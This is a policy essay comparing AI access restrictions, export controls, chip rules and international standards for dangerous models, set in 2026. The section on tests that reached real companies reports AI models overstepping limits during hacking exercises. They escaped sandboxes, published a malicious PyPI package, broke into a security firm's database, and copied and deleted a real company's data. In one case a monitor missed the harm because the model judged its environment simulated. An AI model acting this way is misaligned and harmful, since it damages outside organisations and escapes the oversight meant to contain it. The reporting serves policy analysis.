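Chip controls apply earliest, but until November a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy for use in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

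The rule does this by tying the licence requirement for the physical chip to how the data centre uses it, without declaring that renting a chip is an export. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. That is far too few to train a current frontier model in a reasonable time, but enough to run many copies of a finished one.

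An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites that function as one. A licence can also become necessary after the sale, for example if a data centre buys chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a large Chinese company. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for some buyers with American headquarters.

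This is an ingenious way around a legal difficulty, but chips are an indirect target. The same processor can train a weather model or a hacking model, and the exporter usually can't know which. Chip controls also don't restrict access to a finished model that an American company already offers worldwide.

A control on weights restricts access to the model itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act, and exempted open-weight models. Companies and allied governments objected to the rule, mostly because it also set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced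 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights, so the control list no longer has an entry specifically for them.

The United States thus ended 2026 with a recent precedent for restricting who can use a chatbot, but no listed control on the weights of the model behind it. The missing control matters less in practice than it might seem, even though a government can't recall weights the way it can close or reopen hosted access. Companies with closed models already have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and a licence requirement would not stop theft. The repealed control would have mattered most when a company wanted to run its model in a data centre abroad.

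Restricting hosted access is the most direct measure, since it immediately cuts off people who might misuse the model, and the government can lift it quickly. It also does the most harm to innocent users, because they have already built their work around the model. Reddie warns that it turns companies into gatekeepers that must monitor users and judge their intentions for the state. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on customers' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an attempt to comply with the order.

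A government can avoid much of this damage by acting before release. A company that waits a month for a new model is inconvenienced, but it loses nothing it already had. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach. Trump signed it on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a system a "covered frontier model". The model's developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

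The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so a public release could be much later. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a developer may decline, the definition may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short. It also warns that the government would be collecting sensitive details about the most capable models in one place, making them a target for theft.

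Ten days after Trump signed this order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two frontier models. The order did not forbid this, because it left agencies' existing powers unchanged. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials evaluated security concerns, and OpenAI reportedly agreed. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a review can be when the government has just shown that it can impose a licence requirement instead.

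Defenders of the government might reasonably call this a success, because officials got time to examine GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's existing customers kept the models they already used. Much ordinary regulation also relies on a background threat. But a company that agrees to a request because it fears an unannounced letter is in effect under a licensing system without the published conditions or deadlines that such a system would normally have.

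### China's opposite choice

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. They would exempt access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company in Toronto could therefore keep using a Chinese model hosted on its developer's servers, but the developer might need permission to install the same model on servers in Canada.

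China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The draft adds 40 technologies to China's catalogue, with 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. The additions outside AI are in biomedicine and solar power.

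The proposal is milder than what officials had been discussing. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reported that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and more open ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a tiered approach taking shape in Beijing by August, under which developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

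The October draft would instead leave most AI technology freely exportable, simplify licences for open-source exports, and exempt technology that is already public. Commercial interest probably explains much of this. Chinese developers have won foreign customers with cheap models, and open release is a large part of the models' appeal.

Consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. However, part of the system is already in force, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

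China's distinction is close to the one BIS drew before June between using a service and receiving the technology behind it. It is clearer for companies than the American position, and it helps a state that mainly wants to keep its developers' methods in the country, but it does much less to prevent misuse. The ministry says it wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, yet a criminal abroad could reach such a system through the exempt website. The Chinese government could still order a hosted service to close, but the draft wouldn't require anyone to get permission before offering one.

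### Secret thresholds, political favour and the courts

The case for state action depends on the state knowing when to act. The June letter did not specify what level of ability or jailbreak severity would trigger a restriction, and the NSA's threshold is classified. Because developers don't know the threshold, they can't design models to stay below it.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A published hacking test would show adversaries what American agencies can detect, and developers could train their models to pass it. The executive order also lets agencies share assessments with developers, so a company could learn privately how its own model was assessed. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what happens to a model above the threshold, and how its developer can object. The repealed rule on weights and the November rule on chips both contain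 public numbers, although computing power is much easier to measure than danger. The November rule is already in force, yet anyone can criticise its figure until 19 January 2027, which suggests that the government can act quickly without acting in private.

Without a published threshold, it is also hard to tell whether a restriction reflects judgement or favouritism. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. He also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who described the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and thought the problem easy to resolve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026).

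Later events partly support Sacks. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which makes a vendetta less likely, and the administration also intervened in the release of a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But it sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch, so the two cases do not show that it treated the companies equally. Hegseth's comment does not prove that Commerce shared his motive, but it shows why a company in Anthropic's position would want the criteria in writing.

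The executive order creates another opening for favouritism because it lets officials help choose who gets early access to a covered model. A bank that can search its software for flaws a month before its competitors has an advantage worth paying or lobbying for. Officials have a good reason to put power stations and hospitals first, but the order sets no public criteria for choosing between two banks.

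Courts, which might ordinarily correct such problems, have barely looked at these letters. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. That mostly leaves challengers to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion made such arguments but dropped its suit when access returned, and Anthropic never sued.

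HSF Kramer suggests to other businesses that negotiation may work faster than litigation, and in June it probably did. Defenders of the government could add that judges are slow and see little of the intelligence behind a security decision, so a letter that could take effect only after their review would be useless in an emergency. This is a good argument for letting an order take effect before a court reviews it, but a much weaker one for having no review, since a judge could examine the evidence in private a week later. If every company finds it cheaper to settle, BIS can keep using a reading of the law that no court has tested.

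Several people who favour a government power to stop dangerous models therefore want a different law to authorise it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Amodei, in the essay he published days before the letter, wanted the power to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A House bill from July, introduced after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). An express power would end the argument about whether a chatbot's answer is an export. It would make the government's decisions more predictable only if Congress also specified when officials may use the power and how a company can challenge their decisions.

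## Speed: how long each response takes and how fast capabilities spread

The law that Amodei and Rozenshtein want could take Congress years to pass, whereas Commerce's letter took Fable 5 offline the same evening. Defenders of access restrictions rest much of their case on that difference. They argue that by the time governments agree on a test, anyone will be able to download a model that fails it. Defenders of standards reply that a fast order achieves little if nobody has agreed what the model must do to come back. The two sides are partly measuring speed differently, since defenders of restrictions count the days until something changes and defenders of standards count the days until developers know the rule.

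### Time to a first effect and to a settled rule

| Measure | Clock starts | First effect | Settled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's call to officials, 11 June 2026 | About a day | None; Commerce lifted the order after 18 days but may restore it |
| Repair of Fable 5's safeguards | The order, 12 June 2026 | 18 days, including the government's review | None; the industry's scale for rating jailbreaks was still a proposal in November |
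| EU code of practice | Start of drafting, September 2024 | 10 months, when the duties it explains took effect | 22 months, when the EU could start fining developers |
| European technical standards for the AI Act | The Commission's request, May 2023 | None after 29 months | None after 29 months |
| Typical ISO standard | Start of the project | 18 to 36 months, if on schedule | The same |

The June order was fast because it was a letter to one company. Access restrictions that apply to everyone have been much slower. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad until November 2026. Those four years are longer than ISO's slowest planned schedule. HSF Kramer warns that requirements set by letters to individual companies are more likely to change or be reversed at short notice. It also found in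 late June that the government had still not published the procedures or definitions for its new voluntary review of models.

The 18 days are an upper limit on the repair time, because talks and government testing went on during the same period. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. A smaller developer would probably need longer. Anthropic has since promised a team that watches for jailbreak reports around the clock, so its next emergency fix could come sooner.

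The drafters finished the code of practice in just over nine months, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. That is quick for such a document, but they had a law to work from. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. A country starting without such a law can expect the process to take years.

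For technical standards, ISO (2020) gives its committees a choice of schedules, including 18, 24 and 36 months to publication. On the shortest, a committee has eight months to produce a full draft, which leaves ten for comments, votes and publication. On the other two, those final steps take a year. Standards published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average, longer than any of these schedules. That figure is old, but European standards bodies have also run late recently. The European Commission wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were still so far behind that they agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote.

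The order brought change by far the fastest, but it has done the least to clarify what developers must do. Developers in Europe have known since July 2025 what they must test and report, while American developers still don't know what would prompt a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much these delays matter depends on how soon others can get the same abilities without the developer's permission. Researchers usually measure this by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They take the best open model, find when a closed model first performed as well, and count the time between the two.

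Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months. This method is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software and would presumably like the gap to be small, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

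The most recent estimate is lower. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a big release will look small. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

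All these figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that the developer's own results put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI's tests, chosen in advance and some of them private, put it level with one about eight months old. Some readers will discount CAISI's result because it belongs to a government that competes with China, but *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern. It found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

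Hacking ability matters most here, since it was the reason for the June order. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

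A model can be slightly behind the frontier in general capability but much further behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its weights in July. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in the joint British and American hacking tests that month, while top American models averaged 76.2%. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

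Kimi K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Across all these studies, the lag is plausibly between roughly three and eight months, and five is a reasonable working figure for hacking.

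### The delay calculation

If an open model matches the best closed model L months after its release, a government that blocks everyone from using the closed model on release day delays wide availability by at most about L months. If the government acts d months after the release, it can gain at most L − d months.

Commerce issued its order three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, and lifted it 18 days later. Moonshot published a model with comparable hacking ability 145 days after the order was issued. If the order had stayed in place and worked perfectly, it would have kept that ability out of general circulation for about 145 days.

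If open models trail closed models by L months, then every L months they reach the level that only closed models had at the start of that period. A standard that takes T months arrives after T/L such periods.

| Time to produce the standard (T) | L = 3 months | L = 5 months | L = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, like the drafting of the EU code | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 12 months, as Guterres hopes for his framework | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
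| 18 months, ISO's shortest schedule above | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 36 months, ISO's longest | 12.0 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

If downloadable models match a new frontier capability within five months, a standard that takes 18 months to write would arrive 13 months after anyone could download a model with the capability that prompted it. With a lag of eight months, the standard would still arrive 10 months after that point. Defenders of access restrictions are therefore right that nobody can expect an ordinary technical standard to help with a dangerous model if work on the standard starts only when the model appears.

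However, this calculation omits a good deal, including some factors that favour restrictions. It treats L as fixed, but a restriction could lengthen L by making distillation harder, and chip controls could lengthen it too. The delay could then exceed the original L, but none of these studies measures by how much.

The lag is measured from a closed model's public release, so defenders get more time if a developer gives them a model earlier. Anthropic's Glasswing partners began using an earlier Mythos model in April, about seven months before an open model matched Mythos 5. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily, without a government order.

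How people use the lag matters more than its length. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. An order that shuts out those defenders wastes some of that time. For 18 days in June, most of them could not use either model, while attackers who would later download an open model were not set back.

Security fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 read fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Months of warning about a new ability help little against such an attack, because the defender has only the days between publishing a fix and shipping it.

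Capabilities also tend to get cheaper as they spread. In AISI's July tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. So a restriction may delay both when the first people can afford to attack and when many people can.

T/L's biggest omission is that a government has to wait for a standard only once, which favours standards. A standard that arrives too late for one model still applies to the next from its first day, whereas a government has to start again with a new order for every model. If developers release a new frontier model every few months, a standard that takes 18 months will miss several and could then cover dozens, provided its tests are still useful by then.

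### Whether standards can be faster

The obvious remedy is for a legislature to write the duty into law once and let a technical body update the details as often as needed. For instance, the law could require developers to have their models tested for dangerous hacking ability before release, while the technical body chooses the tests. The EU's AI Act and code of practice already divide the work roughly this way.

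There is decent evidence that testers can keep up. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro a week after the model's release in April, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 also took a week. In July, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. By December the institute had built new ones with stronger security, so renewing this important test took about five months, or one interval in the calculation above. Government staff did this work without needing anyone else's agreement, so it shows how fast technical testing can go but little about how fast governments can agree to rely on it.

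ISO also spends most of its time reaching agreement. Even with a perfect first draft, a committee on the shortest schedule would still need ten months for comments, votes and publication. Skipping a vote, as CEN and CENELEC decided to do, saves more time than faster drafting would. It also removes a chance to object, and countries and small companies that could not afford to send experts to the drafting meetings are likely to lose that chance first. This loss seems acceptable for a test that will be obsolete in a year, but it is harder to accept for the duty itself or for the level of risk at which a developer must stop.

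Frequent updates make results harder to compare. Artificial Analysis changes the evaluations in its main index between versions, so Raschka had to use a separate index to compare models over time. AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks in July because it could compare older models only on those. A regulator could similarly use a fixed set of tasks to measure progress and a changing set to catch new dangers. Developers would still need notice of changes, because a model takes months to train and they would otherwise learn the requirements after paying for the training. A month or two of notice would be shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lag.

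## Reach: which models, people and risks each response covers

Experts can renew a test every five months, but it has no effect on models that nobody has to submit. Access restrictions have a similar gap. Commerce's letter of 12 June took effect within hours, but it covered only two models from one company. The next day the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

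### Five cases

In this table, "domestic" means that the developer is in the country whose government is acting.

| Model | International standard | Safeguards | Access restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, hosted | Covers it once national law applies the standard | Cover every user; the provider can monitor and repair | Covers it at once, but perhaps only for foreign users |
| Foreign, hosted | Covers it if the developer's government joins, or if the developer sells in a member's market | Depend on the foreign developer | Can block the service at home or limit the developer's chips |
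| Open-weight | Can set conditions before publication | Only those trained into the model remain, and users can undo refusals | Could stop a domestic developer from publishing; can't recall copies |
| Used only inside its developer | Covers it only if the text extends to internal use | Possible, but often weaker or switched off | Covers foreign staff; the model keeps running |
| Stolen | Can require security and reporting beforehand | The provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply | Can limit the chips a thief needs |

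A domestic hosted model is the easiest to cover. The government can write a standard into law, the provider sees every request, and an order has to bind only one company. But an order based on nationality does not prevent domestic misuse. Now that Anthropic's privacy policy lets it collect data on nationality, a second order like June's might block only foreigners, and American criminals would still have access to the model.

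A government can do little about a model hosted abroad except restrict access to it at home. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Such a block can protect Italians' data, but it can't stop someone in another country from using the chatbot against an Italian bank. Only the developer or the developer's government can deal with that. China does review models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every public-facing service must pass a security assessment, and that more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. But the review evidently doesn't ensure strong safeguards, since FAR.AI's testers got past those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time.

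Controls on open-weight models have to work almost entirely before the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. An American rule against publishing dangerous weights would bind American developers, but the leading open models are Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The article also notes that closed developers stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open models. Critics of the two companies' position include David Sacks.

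A thief will ignore any standard or licence, so both have to work before the theft, as the EU code does by requiring developers to protect their weights. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that frontier developers are not on course to secure themselves against a state, and that China could take much of the American lead overnight by stealing weights or research secrets or by distilling American models. After a theft, the remaining obstacle is getting enough chips to run the model.

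A restriction can also cover too many people. The June order applied even to American developers' own engineers if they were not American citizens. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, and conclude that the order locked out most of the companies' engineers. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens.

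### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, other developers reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Meta reported that one of its models had also escaped a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

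Anthropic later found a fourth case and published a detailed assessment. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most software written in Python. Registering required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional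 target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

A ban on foreign users would not have prevented any of this, because the developer, Anthropic, was using the models itself in tests it regularly runs before release.

Safeguards could have helped, but the testers had left them off, as is normal when measuring a model's full hacking ability. Anthropic later checked whether its existing protections would have worked on the three cases it had studied in depth. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. These are the developer's own results on incidents it already knew about, so they probably overstate how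 well the safeguards work. They still suggest that much of the gap in protection arose because the safeguards were off during testing.

Newer models behave better, but they still often take harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Better isolation would have stopped Anthropic's four incidents, but it would not have been enough to stop those recorded by AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Axios reports that the institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's models, mostly Mythos 5.

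These incidents are awkward for supporters of international standards, who generally want more testing before release. Each new hacking test means someone runs a capable model without its usual safeguards. A standard therefore has to cover how testers work as well as what they measure. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models this way. A shared version of these requirements would be narrow enough to agree on fairly quickly, and should also bind government testers.

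### Models that stay inside the company

Rules tied to release assume that developers eventually release their most dangerous models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that developers may stop doing so. More than two dozen sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

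The sources are anonymous, and their fears are not a measurement of risk. But some capabilities of internal models are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face breach. One of the four models in Anthropic's incidents was also an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

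Developers rely on such models for ordinary work. In August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that performed noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. Its staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and described it as one of many exploratory models it routinely trains.

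Most existing rules would barely affect a model that its developer uses only internally. The American executive order offers the government a preview before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, so there would be no preview of a model that is never shared. An export control could keep foreign employees from using the model, but American employees could still use it, and it would keep its access to the company's systems. The Paris Call commits developers to being able to shut down internal models, but not to letting outsiders test them.

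The EU's AI Act can cover models that are never released on their own. According to its preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a product has placed that model on the market. The exception is a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception could soon matter a great deal, because Mills reports that some people want developers to keep frontier models in-house and sell products in science, mathematics and business based on them. A model that designs a drug or writes a customer's software is arguably essential to the product, even if customers never use the model directly. A court or regulator would have to decide whether the exception applies to a model that only helps to train its successor.

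Anthropic told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If either company holds its best models back, rules tied to release will cover only weaker models just as the internal ones become more dangerous. A rule triggered by the size of the training run, or by what a model may do inside the company, would cover those internal models too.

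### Whether chip controls held China back

Chip controls apply before a foreign developer has a model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so these controls are the best test of how far a national restriction can reach.

Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls' record a cautionary tale. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite the controls, and perhaps because of them, since Chinese developers had to build cheaper systems and then released them for free. Their evidence includes usage data from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, an open family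 of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a similar view, that the chip controls had "underdelivered".

The OpenRouter figure covers developers who shop around, often on price, and leaves out the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is good evidence that Chinese models have spread widely, but it is little help in judging how capable they are.

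Other researchers look at hardware and find a very large gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units at one of China's largest AI data centres, then worked out how much power the equipment below could draw. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range would be about 12%.

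The national figures are similar to those for the single site. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2 alone. This total excludes Huawei's older chips and China's Nvidia chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and say that export controls limit Huawei's best ways of catching up.

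Both sides can be right, because one compares the best model each country has built and the other compares computing capacity, which determines how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many copies of a model people can use at once. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in models and about sevenfold in computing power.

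More chips also bring diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research only 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly the square root of the hardware advantage, so a rival with a quarter of the chips would still work at about half the speed.

A follower also needs fewer chips than a leader, because it can learn from published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation as one of three American inputs that kept Chinese developers close, along with smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented just outside China. The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the Chinese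 company Megaspeed may have reached China.

Open release further weakens the link between a country's chips and the use of its models. When a bank in Brazil runs Qwen, it uses its own hardware or rents someone else's. Chinese models can therefore handle most of OpenRouter's traffic without China having the chips to serve it.

None of this shows what would have happened without the controls. The gap between models might have closed sooner, or Chinese developers might have had less reason to economise. The controls are also not the only cause of the hardware gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, although it was better than any domestic chip they could get.

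The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. That is a real achievement if the concern is Chinese research or military use at a vast scale. It offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal needs only one good model and can download it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a kind of software inside its borders. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. They could usually get one only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. Americans could buy browsers with 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many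 possible values.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal authorities investigated him until 1996 but brought no charges. The controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption programs from published mathematics.

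By then American companies were losing sales to foreign ones, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption everywhere. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had also sued the government, and in 1996 a federal court agreed with him that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel upheld that view in 1999, though the court later withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single review.

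US export controls on encryption had some effect, although a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, concludes that nobody can control the export of mathematics once researchers publish it. For years, ordinary people outside the United States used browsers with weak encryption, while anyone determined to hide something could get PGP. In 2015, after the law had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

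Governments can control access to hosted models more easily than they could control the encryption program PGP. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, so one leaked copy was enough for it to spread. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can shut off access. A frontier model is also far harder to rebuild. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power, even for a developer that has read every paper on AI. Controls on hosted access should therefore hold out against determined people for longer than the encryption controls did.

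An open-weight model is much more like PGP, although the largest ones need more than a home computer. Because open models follow closed ones within months, the PGP precedent eventually applies to most abilities that are first available only through a provider's interface. The legal question of whether code is speech may also return. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Nobody can read ideas in a model's weights the way another programmer could read them in Bernstein's code.

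### A standard that most computing power supports

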